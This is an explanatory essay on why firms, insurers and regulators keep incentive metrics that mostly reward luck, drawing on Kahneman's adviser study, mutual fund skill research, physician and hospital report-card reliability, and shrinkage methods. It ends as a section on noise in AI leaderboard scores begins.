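# Why institutions keep incentive metrics after evidence shows they reward noise

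## What it means for a metric to reward noise

An incentive metric is a number used to decide someone's pay, promotion, funding, publication or public rank. Investment firms set bonuses by annual returns, health insurers rank physicians by how their patients fare, and AI companies advertise their rankings on public leaderboards of test scores. Any such number reflects both the performer's skill and luck, and statisticians can estimate how much each contributes. Sometimes they find that the number reflects mostly luck, and the institution keeps using it as an incentive anyway.

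*Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes a firm where this probably happened. The firm gave financial advice to very wealthy clients and had invited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to speak to its advisers. At his request, it sent him the investment results of about 25 anonymous advisers over eight consecutive years. Each adviser's year-end bonus depended mainly on that year's results. Kahneman ranked the advisers within each year and correlated the rankings for every pair of years, which gave 28 correlations with an average of 0.01. A correlation of 1 would mean that the advisers finished in the same order in both years, while 0 would mean that knowing one year's order is no help in guessing the other's.

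On the evening before the talk, Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler had dinner with the executives who set the bonuses and asked them to guess the figure. The executives expected it to be low, but none of them expected zero. Kahneman and Thaler told them that, at least in building portfolios, the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. The executives calmly accepted this, and the advisers reacted just as calmly the next morning. Kahneman writes that he is "quite sure" the firm soon ignored the findings and carried on as before. This is his inference, as he did not follow up on what the firm did with its bonuses.

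### Noise, bias and gaming

Noise is the part of a score that would change if someone measured the same performer again. Bias is error that repeats in the same direction, as when a test always rejects one kind of correct answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate the difference with a shooting arcade. An onlooker can predict roughly where a team's next shot will land if its earlier shots all landed close together but off target, but not if they were scattered at random.

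In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explained to Nesterak that the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Suppose a scoring system marks one physician 5 points too low every year because her patients are sicker than the system allows for, and luck moves her score by about 12 points either way. Her average squared error in a single year is 25 + 144 = 169. Averaging eight years of scores would cut the noise term from 144 to 18, but the bias term would stay at 25 however many years were averaged.

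Noise is also harder to notice. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody can find it in a single judgment, because it exists only as a spread across many. The interview gives the example of an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent when pricing the same case, when they actually differed by about 55 percent. Those are differences between judges, whereas the wealth advisers' scores varied from year to year for the same person, but people seem to overlook both in much the same way. Each bonus at the advisory firm presumably looked reasonable when it was awarded. The problem showed up only in a table of correlations that, as far as Kahneman could tell, no one there had thought to compute.

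Gaming differs from both noise and bias in that performers raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Physician report cards suffer from all three. Healthcare Economist's *Why Physician Report Cards Don't Work* (2009) summarizes a study of diabetic patients in which differences in physicians' practice accounted for 4 percent or less of the variation in measures such as hospitalization and control of blood sugar. Much of the rest is variation between patients, which a physician with few such patients cannot average out. The bias comes from imperfect risk adjustment, the correction for how ill the patients were to begin with. A physician could also improve her figures by dropping her one to three sickest patients. A small sample therefore often makes a score easy to game as well as noisy, whereas removing three patients from a thousand would barely change the average.

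At the advisory firm, the near-zero correlation between advisers' rankings in different years is evidence against bias as well as skill. If some advisers had scored well every year because they took bigger risks or had easier clients, their rankings would have repeated, but on average they did not.

### Reliability and regression to the mean

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between performers, on a scale from 0 to 1. John L. Adams set out the arithmetic in *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial on scoring physicians that he wrote for the research organization RAND. For a score that averages n periods:

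reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance / n)

Reliability equals true variance / (true variance + noise variance / n), where n is the number of periods, patients or test questions measured. True variance is how much performers really differ, and noise variance is how much luck varies one performer's score in a single measurement. Only the ratio of the two variances matters, so this example gives advisers a true variance of 1 and a yearly noise variance of 9. One year of results has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, and eight years have 1 / (1 + 9/8), or about 0.47. According to RAND, psychometricians want about 0.90 before they draw conclusions about an individual, and 0.70 to 0.80 for groups. An adviser in this example would need 81 years of results to reach 0.90.

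How this affects a bonus depends on the rule for awarding it. RAND calculated how often a scheme that rewards the top quarter of scores picks the wrong people. The top row below shows a pure lottery, added for comparison.

| Reliability | Truly in the top quarter, but missed | Truly below it, but rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 75% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 61% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 42% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 6% |

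Awarding bonuses on one year of results, with a reliability of 0.10, is only a little better than choosing recipients at random. At a reliability of 0.45, close to the eight-year figure, about two in five of the best performers still get no bonus.

RAND warns that a metric's reliability can change with the group being measured. The same measure can be reliable across a whole country and unreliable within one city, because the physicians in one city may differ less from each other. It can also become less reliable as everyone improves and the scores bunch near the maximum. Similarly, the advisers in Kahneman's result, whom one firm hired by one standard, may all be competent and roughly equally so, in which case their ranking is noise despite their skill. Kahneman himself says that professional investors take a good deal of money from amateurs. But a bonus that depends on rank rewards differences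 between colleagues, and the correlations are about those differences.

High reliability does not show that a score measures the right thing. If one physician's patients are always poorer or sicker than another's, the resulting gap in their scores will recur every year, and the formula will count it as signal. Nieser and Sox-Harris also note in *Differentiating quality of care across health care providers* that different ways of calculating reliability can give different estimates, and that reliability is one of the criteria for measures in US Medicare's public reporting and payment schemes.

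When reliability is low, extreme scores do not last. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm mark, who will on average get a less extreme mark in the final. A very high mark usually includes some luck, which does not carry over, so the next mark tends to be lower even though the student is no less able. This is regression to the mean. In the simplest case, the share of a lead over the average that remains equals the reliability. At a reliability of 0.10, an adviser who beats the firm's average by 10 percentage points this year should beat it by about 1 point next year.

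The same effect makes whoever ranks first look better than they are. Shiffrin and colleagues mention the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which usually found less oil than it expected where it had won drilling rights at auction. A winning bid tends to come from an estimate that was too high, and more bidders make this worse. In much the same way, the top result among 25 advisers tends to overstate that adviser's skill.

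People readily mistake regression to the mean for a causal effect. In his Nobel autobiography, Kahneman describes having each member of an audience toss two coins at a target behind their back, with no feedback. Most of those who did best on the first toss did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved. If someone had praised the good throws and scolded the bad ones, praise would have looked harmful and scolding effective. Similarly, when a firm pays advisers by a noisy score, most of the worst-paid will score better the following year, and executives may well credit the bonus scheme. Their everyday experience can then make the metric seem effective even when the correlations are evidence against it.

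### What eight years of results can rule out

If each adviser's skill stays constant and luck is independent from year to year, the correlation between two years' results equals the reliability of one year's results. The average correlation of 0.01 is therefore an estimate of that reliability, and because it has a margin of error, it does not prove that the advisers were equally skilled.

Two random orderings of 25 people will show some correlation by accident, typically about 1/√24, or 0.20, positive or negative. Averaging 28 such correlations shrinks the typical error to 0.20/√28, or about 0.04, so the true yearly correlation could be as high as about 0.09, two standard errors above Kahneman's average of 0.01. At 0.09, the noise variance is about ten times the true variance, and the formula gives an eight-year average a reliability of 1 / (1 + 10/8), or about 0.44. If the true correlation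 is 0.01, the reliability is less than 0.08. Kahneman's data are consistent with both values, though they would call for quite different treatment of an adviser with a long and good record.

The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the advisers as independent. Colleagues at one firm are likely to share research and own many of the same stocks, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 unrelated advisers would. Skill is hard to detect even in much larger collections of fund returns. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* reports simulations in which a standard method for sorting skilled funds from lucky ones classed many funds with a true edge of 2 percent a year as having none.

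Kahneman's verdict holds for the firm's practice of paying people each year for that year's rank. Even a reliability of 0.09, the top of the plausible range, makes a yearly bonus nearly a lottery. A longer record could still have been useful. If the firm had used an eight-year average, nearly half of the variation in that average would have reflected the adviser, on the most favorable estimate.

### When an institution counts as keeping a metric

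Retention means that an institution keeps tying rewards to a metric after evidence against it has reached the people with power over it. This excludes institutions that never received the evidence. It also excludes those that still publish the number but no longer pay or promote people by it, since they have given it up as an incentive metric. An institution that moves from a yearly score to an eight-year average has revised the metric, so that isn't retention either.

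The dinner Kahneman describes meets only half of this test. The evidence clearly reached the executives who set the bonuses, because they were at the table. Kahneman is only guessing about what they did at the next year-end, though his guess is plausible.

In another story from his article, Kahneman himself saw a test stay in use after evidence that it predicted poorly, but it is not certain that the test rewarded noise. As a young officer in the Israeli Army's Psychology Branch, he helped grade candidates for officer training by watching groups of eight strangers try to get themselves and a log over a wall about six feet high. The grades helped decide who was eligible. Every few months the assessors compared their forecasts with the judgments of commanders at the officer school, and found the forecasts only slightly better than blind guesses. The next batch of candidates arrived the following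 day, and the assessors graded them just as confidently as before. But they were following orders, and Kahneman does not say whether anyone with the authority to drop the test ever saw the figures. He suspects that accidents, such as who happened to be standing near the wall, decided who looked like a leader, but the exercise might instead have measured some stable trait that officer training did not call for.

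### Three explanations and two rivals

Suppose the firm did carry on. There are at least five accounts of why, and they differ in what should change the executives' minds.

Kahneman himself offers the identity explanation, that people reject or ignore the evidence because the metric supports their view of themselves as skilled. An executive who drove him to the airport told him, a little defensively, that nobody could take away what he had done for the firm. In *The Human Side of Decision Making (2012)*, an interview in an investment consultants' journal, Kahneman recalls a financial adviser who telephoned to scold him for leaving, although none of the funds he had recommended a year earlier was among the big winners. The adviser had nothing left to sell him, and Kahneman took the overconfidence to be sincere. Lucky results seem to produce this kind of belief quite easily. In an experiment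 in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had guessed more coin flips correctly expected to guess better in future, while people who only watched the coins showed no such effect. If identity is the cause, resistance should be strongest among people who score well on the metric. Kahneman's article also mentions threats to people's livelihood, a separate motive because someone protecting an income may fully believe the evidence.

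The sunk-cost explanation is that people keep the metric because of what they have already spent on it or because they have publicly committed to it. The firm had paid bonuses based on these scores for eight years, and dropping them would have meant admitting that much of the money had gone to people who were lucky. If this explanation is right, a new chief executive who had no part in those decisions should find it easier to drop the scores.

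In the coordination explanation, each user would accept a better metric but would lose by being the only one to drop the shared one. This doesn't require error or wounded pride. If rival firms keep paying for a good year, a firm that stops may lose the people who have just had one. Its executives could agree with Kahneman completely and still keep the metric. If this explanation is right, they should switch quickly once their competitors do.

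Defensibility, the first of the rival accounts, is a metric's value as a justification to superiors or outsiders, whatever it predicts. A bonus based on a published return is easier to explain to a disappointed adviser than one based on a manager's opinion. Defensibility can be hard to distinguish from coordination. In *The Human Side of Decision Making*, Kahneman says that a pension fund which ignores what other funds are doing will "get severely punished" if it then loses money, so following the herd is safe. That would fit either account. The difference should appear when all the other funds are ready to change metrics. A fund with only a coordination problem will change with them, while a fund that needs a justification will change only if the new metric protects it as well as the old one did.

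The other rival explanation is that the metric is still worth having. A noisy score may discourage carelessness or be the best measure available at the price, and in some formal models keeping it is the reasonable choice. Kahneman's correlations cannot rule this out. If the hope of a bonus makes all 25 advisers work equally hard, their results apart from luck will differ very little, so their ranking will be nearly all luck. The year-to-year correlation will then be close to zero even though the bonus is motivating them.

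## Reliability studies in finance and medicine

Kahneman's sample of 25 advisers is too small to settle how much of an investment record is luck. Finance researchers have done similar checks on thousands of mutual funds, and health researchers have done them on physicians, surgeons and hospitals. Most find low reliability, but the published figures range from 0 to above 0.8, partly because the studies used different methods.

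### Funds with the skill taken out

Among several thousand funds, some will have excellent records by luck alone, so researchers test whether there are more excellent records than luck would produce. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used the monthly returns of 3,156 actively managed US stock funds between 1984 and 2006. For each fund they estimated alpha, the fund's average return above that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to the market, small companies and cheap "value" stocks.

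They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns, which left each fund with the same ups and downs but an alpha of exactly zero. Next, they drew 273 months at random, with repeats, and used the same months for every fund, so that funds that rise and fall together still did so in the simulation. They estimated all the alphas again from the drawn months, and repeated the drawing and estimation for a total of 10,000 runs.

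The table compares the t-statistics of real and simulated funds. A t-statistic is the measured alpha divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to luck.

| Rank among funds | Simulated, true alpha zero | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th percentile | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
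| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, real funds do worse than the simulated ones at almost every percentile. A fund at the 90th percentile beat its passive equivalent by more than 3.3 percent a year over its whole record, and most investors would consider its manager exceptional. Yet in about 90 percent of the simulations, the fund at that rank did even better. Fama and French infer that most funds near that rank have a negative true alpha. A true alpha of zero is a fairly demanding standard, since a manager needs some skill just to earn back the fees.

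Before fees, the real results spread wider at both ends than luck would spread them, which is evidence of both skill and its opposite. Fama and French estimated how much skill varies by adding true alphas of various sizes to the simulated funds and looking for the best match to the real results. A standard deviation of about 1.25 percent a year fitted best, meaning that roughly one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25 percent. The standard error of a fund's measured alpha averaged 3.4 percent across records of very different lengths. With these two figures, the reliability formula gives 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 0.12. Managers therefore seem to differ in skill, but one fund's record is a poor guide to its manager's skill.

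Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, point out that this test by Fama and French admitted funds with as few as eight months of returns. When a random draw includes very few months from such a fund, luck can give it an enormous t-statistic. The simulation then produces too many extreme records, which makes real funds look less exceptional by comparison. An earlier simulation by Kosowski and colleagues (2006) has the opposite fault of finding outperformers too often, even when every fund has an alpha of zero. After correcting the Fama and French method, Harvey and Liu get results between those of the two earlier studies.

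Researchers have a similar dispute over how many funds are skilled. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers put about 75 percent of funds at zero alpha after expenses. According to *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, they put another 24.4 percent below zero and only 0.6 percent above it. In the simulations mentioned earlier, their method missed 65 percent of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 percent, so skilled funds may well be more common than 0.6 percent. That is little help to someone setting a bonus, because the noise in returns that causes the method to miss skilled funds would cause a bonus committee to miss them too.

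### Whether winners repeat

Tests of performance persistence count how many of the funds that did well in one period also did well in the next. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, followed 334 large-company US stock funds that finished 2021 in the top half of their category. If each year's ranking were random, 6.25 percent of them would have stayed in the top half for all of the next four years; 4.5 percent did. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the scorecard and sells the indexes that competing passive funds track, treats the result as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck.

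Coin tosses would leave about 21 funds rather than 15, but a shortfall that size would often occur by chance. Funds investing in medium-sized and small companies did slightly better than chance, at 8.2 and 9.8 percent.

Of the 334 funds, 196 were still in the top half after 2022, 23 after 2023, 17 after 2024 and 15 after 2025. Coin tosses would have halved the group each year, but nearly nine in ten of the remaining funds dropped out in 2023, and most of those that survived that year then stayed. The most likely reason is that many of these funds favored a kind of stock that did well in 2022 and badly in 2023.

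A run of good years can come from something other than the manager's skill. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49 percent were still there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice what chance would give. An investment firm that checked its bonus scheme on those three years alone might have concluded that it was rewarding skill. But of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for the three years to December 2022, 49 percent moved into the top quarter over the next three years, while only 6 percent of the top quarter stayed there.

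One of the scorecard's comparisons is unfair to fund managers. Ganti and colleagues write that if performance were random, 50 percent of the funds in the top half over one five-year period would be there again over the next, and that funds fell well short of this. In the large-company category, the figure was 39.6 percent. But about a quarter of the earlier winners had closed, merged or changed style by then, and the scorecard counts them all as failures to repeat. Among those still in the category, 53 percent were in the top half again. Performance did reverse among small-company funds, where only about one in five of the surviving winners repeated.

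Performance persistence is stronger in some other markets. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 16 percent of European stock funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there for five years running, when about 6 percent would be expected to by chance. Among US funds holding high-yield bonds, which are loans to riskier companies, 56 percent of the top half over one five-year period were in the top half over the next. That might reflect skill, or it might reflect bias if some funds always take more risk than others and the ranking rewards them for it.

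Fama and French object to tests of performance persistence that rank funds on short-term returns, because these rankings mostly reflect noise. The "winners" include both skilled and lucky managers, so as a group they will barely outperform later even if some of them are very good. Weak persistence is therefore strong evidence against paying managers by short-term rank, but much weaker evidence that none of them has skill.

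### How long skill takes to show

How long would a good manager need to prove it? The economist John Cochrane, in notes on the Fama and French paper, writes the luck in an average return as sigma divided by the square root of T. Here sigma is the yearly tracking error, the standard deviation of the gap between the manager's return and the market's, and T is the number of years. The t-statistic is the average yearly excess return divided by that luck, so

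t = yearly excess return × √years / yearly tracking error

and solving for the number of years gives

years = (t × yearly tracking error / yearly excess return)²

By convention, researchers start to take a result seriously at a t-statistic of about 2, which luck alone would exceed only about once in 40 tries. A manager who beats the market by 1 percent a year with a tracking error of 6 percent needs (2 × 6 / 1)² = 144 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Luck would still leave half of such managers below 2 at that point, and an 80 percent chance of passing takes about 290 years. By the same formula, an edge of 2 percent takes 36 years and one of 3 percent takes 16. The formula also assumes that the edge never changes, which nobody would expect of one person even over a single career.

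Actual pay contracts use much shorter periods. Since 2005, US regulators have required mutual funds to disclose how they pay their managers. *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Ma, Tang and Gomez, 2018) examined these disclosures for over 4,500 funds between 2006 and 2011 and found that 79 percent explicitly tied the manager's bonus to investment performance. The evaluation period ranged from one quarter to ten years and averaged three years. The table below applies the formula to those periods, again with a tracking error of 6 percent. The last column assumes that the true spread in skill is 1.25 percent, Fama and French's estimate.

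| Length of record | Yearly edge needed to expect a t of 2 | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 0.01 |
| 1 year | 12% | 0.04 |
| 3 years | 6.9% | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 3.8% | 0.30 |
| 144 years | 1% | 0.86 |

Over the average window of three years, reliability is only slightly above 0.10. At a reliability of 0.10, according to RAND's figures, a bonus for the top quarter misses about three in five of the people who deserve it. Even over the longest window in any of the contracts, luck accounts for 70 percent of the variation.

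Among funds that gave figures for maximum bonuses, about 70 percent set the maximum at or above the manager's salary, and 35 percent set it at more than twice the salary. In *Paid for Investment Skill?*, Ibert, Kaniel and colleagues (2017) caution that descriptions of contracts leave it unclear how much pay varies with performance. A fund might offer a large maximum bonus but pay everyone about the same.

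It is also uncertain whether such bonuses improve results. A working paper, *Portfolio Manager Compensation in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (2014), reported that funds with performance bonuses did better afterward, especially when the evaluation window was long. The later study by Ma and colleagues found little difference in later performance between pay arrangements after controlling for many characteristics of the fund, the manager and the firm. They saw this as consistent with each firm having chosen the contract that suits it. If so, the comparison cannot show what would happen if a firm dropped its bonus.

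### Skill that returns do not show

The best-known defense of fund managers is that they can be skilled even though their returns don't persist. It comes from a model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green (2004), which Fama and French outline. In the model, each manager has a fixed ability to beat the market before costs, but costs rise as the fund grows, because large trades move prices and good ideas run out. Investors move their money to managers whose returns make them seem skilled, until the funds are so large that investors can expect no excess return.

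Suppose one manager can beat the market by 4 percent on a small sum and another by 2 percent. Both charge a fee of 1 percent, and each extra $100 million lowers either manager's return by 1 percentage point. Investors pour money into the first fund until it reaches $300 million, where 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. The second stops growing at $100 million, where 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Their investors then do equally well, and a test of performance persistence shows none, although one manager has twice the ability of the other. The difference appears in their annual fees, which are $3 million for the first and $1 million for the second.

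Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2015) measured a fund's skill in dollars, multiplying its excess return before fees by the amount of money it manages. They reported that differences in skill between funds lasted for years. By this measure, a fund that earns a 1 percent excess return on $300 million adds $3 million, while a fund that earns the same return on $100 million adds $1 million.

Fama and French reject much of the model. It predicts that investors break even after fees, but the funds in their sample trailed their passive equivalents by 0.8 to 1.0 percent a year. It also implies that active investors as a group beat the market before costs, which is impossible because one active investor's gain is another's loss. Their evidence on fund size is mixed. The best large funds have weaker records than the best small ones, as expected if costs rise with size. But the worst large funds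 are at least as bad as the worst small ones, even though the model implies that investors should have left them.

Even if the model fails in these ways, it shows why a zero correlation between one year's returns and the next does not prove that managers lack skill. Money flowing to skilled managers may have canceled the effect of their skill on returns. But the model does not justify a bonus based on returns. If Berk and Green are right, skilled and unskilled managers have the same expected return, and any difference between them in a given year is luck. Their model is a reason to pay managers by fund size or fees. Only 19.6 percent of the funds in Ma and colleagues' sample mentioned assets as a factor in the bonus, though about half linked it to the whole firm's profits.

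Measuring in dollars does not remove the noise either. The $300 million fund has an edge of 1 percent, or $3 million a year, and a tracking error of 6 percent, which moves its result by about $18 million either way. Detecting the edge still takes (2 × 18 / 3)² = 144 years. Fund size fluctuates less, but it measures skill well only if investors can tell skill from luck, and they have to judge from the same noisy returns.

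### Physicians' report cards

In medicine, more data can accumulate in a single year because a physician sees many patients, but those patients differ enormously. The 4 percent figure in the previous section comes from *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards” for Assessing the Costs* (1999), by Hofer, Hayward and colleagues. They studied 3,642 diabetic patients of 232 physicians at a health maintenance organization, a teaching clinic and a group of private practices. After adjusting for how ill and how poor the patients were, they found that physicians accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in office visits and 1 percent of the variation in hospital stays.

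An effect of 4 percent means that a score based on one patient has a reliability of 0.04. Averaging over more patients raises the reliability. The table shows by how much, using the formula from the previous section and the numbers of diabetic patients that physicians in the study had.

| Diabetic patients | Who had that many | Reliability for office visits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Average physician in the study sample | 0.40 |
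| 29 | Median physician at the health maintenance organization | 0.55 |
| 60 | More than 90% of physicians there had fewer | 0.71 |
| 85 | No physician there had more | 0.78 |
| 100 | Nobody | 0.81 |

Hofer and colleagues give 0.80 as the usual minimum reliability for decisions about an individual, and none of the more than 250 physicians at that organization could reach it. Diabetes is also a favorable case because it is one of the most common chronic illnesses. For hospital stays, where the physician accounts for only 1 percent of the variation, even 100 patients would give a reliability of 0.50.

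Unreliable scores also make physicians look more different than they are. Based on raw laboratory costs at the same organization, bringing the most expensive tenth of physicians down to the level of the cheapest tenth would save an estimated $113 per diabetic patient a year. Adjusting for noise reduced the estimate to about $40.

Very specific measures can be more reliable. Hofer and colleagues cite a study in which the practitioner accounted for up to 24 percent of the variation in how well patients on the heart drug digoxin were managed. But performance on one guideline in that study barely correlated with performance on any other, so an overall quality score would average out the differences. And only a few of a physician's patients take any one drug, so the samples are again small.

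The reliability of physicians' cost scores varies widely by specialty. In *Physician Cost Profiling*, Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues (2010) found median reliabilities from 0.05 for vascular surgeons to 0.79 for gastroenterologists and for ear, nose and throat specialists. Publishing every physician's score would therefore give patients mostly noise about vascular surgeons but quite useful information about gastroenterologists. Overall, 59 percent of physicians had scores with a reliability below 0.70.

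The same researchers considered an insurance plan that labels the cheapest quarter of physicians "lower cost" and estimated that it would put 22 percent of physicians in the wrong group. Labeling a random quarter would misplace 37.5 percent, so the cost scores eliminate only about two-fifths of the errors that random labeling would produce.

More data per physician does not reliably fix this. *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?*, a research summary by Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010), reports no clear link between reliability and the number of episodes of care behind a score. Reliability depends as much on how far physicians in a specialty really differ. The summary also reports that between 17 and 61 percent of physicians would change cost category under a different rule for assigning patients to physicians. Each rule would give the same answer every time, so these changes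 aren't noise, but they are a separate reason to doubt that the category describes the physician.

### Surgeons and small hospitals

Deaths after surgery are important and easy to count, but they are rare, and most surgeons and many hospitals do too few operations of any one kind for their death rates to be reliable. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* uses the example of imaginary hospitals that all have a true death rate of 10 percent after heart bypass surgery. A hospital that does 100 operations a year will usually record a rate between 4 and 16 percent. For one that does 500, the article gives a range of 8.8 to 11.2 percent, assuming that the yearly number of deaths varies by the same amount at every hospital. Chance alone would give a somewhat wider range, about 7.4 to 12.6 percent. Either way, small hospitals will fill both the top and the bottom of a league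 table even when every hospital is equally good.

*In-hospital mortality after stomach cancer surgery in Spain* recounts that a federal agency had approved death rates for eight operations as criteria for judging the quality of US hospitals. In 2004, Dimick and colleagues questioned whether these rates suit hospitals that seldom perform some of the operations. The problem remains in newer data. *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* reports that a quarter of US hospitals did fewer than 10 cancer operations on patients in traditional Medicare over three years. That is too few for any statistical method to produce a useful death rate.

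The review *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes a study by Quinn and colleagues that used 30 months of unusually detailed records on 2,724 surgeons at 51 Illinois hospitals. The median reliability of the study's outcome measures for individual surgeons was 0.1, about the same as that of a mutual fund's three-year return.

In England, Walker and colleagues warned in 2013 that publishing surgeons' death rates could create false complacency. A surgeon who does few operations will almost never stand out statistically, and the public may take that as proof of competence. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* treats a surgeon as an outlier only when the death rate lies above the upper 95 percent confidence limit around the average. By that rule, if 2 percent of patients die on average and a surgeon does about 50 operations a year,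 the limit is about 12 percent, so it takes seven deaths in a year to cross it. A surgeon whose true death rate is double the average would cross it in fewer than one year in 100, and one whose rate is five times the average in about one year in four.

### Hospital readmissions and the choice of method

Medicare, the US health program for older people, cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Thompson, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) used records from six states for 2011 to 2013 to estimate the reliability of Medicare's readmission rates. Rates for surgical procedures met the usual reliability standard at most hospitals, while rates for medical conditions typically did not. About a quarter of the penalty money depended on unreliable rates.

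Healthcare Economist's *Are quality bonus payments based on hospital readmissions reliable* (2016) reports that readmission rates were more reliable for heart bypass surgery than for heart failure. Heart failure had the most cases of any condition in the study, but its reliability was among the worst because hospitals' rates were fairly similar, ranging from 16 to 36 percent. Rates for bypass surgery ranged from 11 to 47 percent, and that wider spread more than made up for the smaller samples.

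Glance, Nerenz and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict this. In *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, they compared hospitals' scores on 28 Medicare measures in two successive releases and found a median reliability of 0.78. Heart failure readmissions, among the least reliable measures in Thompson and colleagues' study, had a reliability of 0.81.

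However, the two releases share about two-thirds of the patients behind each score, because one covers 2014 to 2017 and the other 2015 to 2018. Two such scores would correlate at about 0.67 even if all hospitals were identical. If r is the reliability of a single three-year score, the expected correlation is r + (1 − r) × 2/3, so a correlation of 0.78 corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.34. This correction is rough and cannot be right for every measure, since a few correlate below 0.67. The correlations for readmission rates all lie between 0.78 and 0.81, which would put the reliability of those rates between about 0.34 and 0.43.

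The same correction also narrows the gap between reliability estimates for veterans' hospitals and those for hospitals across the US. Nieser and Sox-Harris applied four methods of calculating reliability to two Medicare measures in veterans' hospitals. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 0.23 for complications after hip and knee replacement, and from 0.10 to 0.22 for deaths after heart attacks. Glance and colleagues report 0.75 and 0.78 for measures of the same outcomes across US hospitals. Correcting for the shared patients lowers those figures to about 0.25 and 0.34, much closer to the results for veterans' hospitals. Some real difference may remain, because hospitals within one system could well be more alike than hospitals across the country.

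Other methods instead understate reliability. One common approach divides each hospital's patients at random into two halves and correlates the halves' scores. When Medicare reports three years of data, each half contains only a year and a half's worth, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full score (National Quality Forum, *Split Half Reliability Method Examples*, 2018). A standard adjustment, 2r / (1 + r), turns a correlation of 0.50 between halves into a reliability of 0.67 for the full score. Because the result depends on the method, an official who wants a measure to pass a threshold of 0.70 has some room to choose a method that passes it.

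Glance and colleagues also counted how many hospitals changed group from one release to the next. About 43 percent moved to a different quarter of the ranking, even though the releases shared patients, and 70 percent moved to a different tenth. Medicare uses tenths in several of its payment programs. Under a grouping that only separated statistical outliers from everyone else, about 4 percent changed group, mainly because nearly all hospitals counted as average.

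The relationship between reliability and movement between quarters also depends on hospital size. Across all hospitals, measures with higher reliability surprisingly had slightly more movement. After the researchers excluded hospitals with fewer than 500 cases, more than half of the total, each extra 0.1 of reliability was associated with about 7 percentage points less movement. A single reliability figure for a measure is therefore a poor guide to how it performs for small hospitals.

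### Shrinkage and its cost

Statisticians have a standard remedy for noisy scores called shrinkage, and Medicare builds it into its hospital measures. It pulls each score toward the average, and pulls harder when the score is less reliable:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (raw score − average)

Suppose the average death rate is 10 percent. A small hospital records 20 percent, but its rate has a reliability of only 0.2, so its adjusted rate is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 percent. A large hospital records 14 percent with a reliability of 0.8, so its adjusted rate is 13.2 percent. After adjustment, the large hospital looks worse than the small one. The adjusted rates are sensible best guesses because most small hospitals with very high death rates have mainly been unlucky, and their later rates will tend to fall back toward the average (regression to the mean).

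But some small hospitals do perform badly, and shrinkage can hide them. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals that each did 200 heart bypass operations, and gave some of the hospitals twice the average rate of death or major complications. Models with shrinkage missed 90.6 percent of these bad hospitals, and models without it missed 65.3 percent. But models with shrinkage made fewer false accusations. Only 5.3 percent of the hospitals they flagged as poor were in fact average, compared with 38.9 percent for models without it.

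Shrinkage also weakens the incentive. If a small hospital with a reliability of 0.2 cuts its death rate by 5 percentage points, its adjusted score improves by only 1 point, and a bonus based on that score will hardly reward the effort. When everyone has the same amount of data, as Kahneman's advisers did, shrinkage moves every score the same proportion of the way toward the average. This doesn't change the ranking, so a firm that pays by rank would pay the same bonuses as before.

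*On the accuracy of classifying hospitals on their performance measures* (He, Selck and Normand, 2014) compares raw averages and shrinkage with methods that classify hospitals by probability, such as the probability that a hospital's true rate exceeds some limit. The accuracy of all these methods depends on the reliability of the data, the mix of hospital sizes and where the cutoffs fall. Choosing among them means deciding whether it is worse to label an average hospital as bad or to overlook a bad one. Glance, Li and Dick favor shrinkage because they assume the first mistake does more harm. Hospital managers would probably accept that assumption more readily than patients about to have surgery.

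## Reliability studies of AI leaderboards

Noise is much easier to measure in AI scores than in medicine or finance. Researchers can run an AI model on the same test fifty times, and it keeps no memory of its earlier attempts, whereas a surgeon cannot repeat last year's operations on the same patients. Since 2025, several research groups have measured the noise in AI scores.

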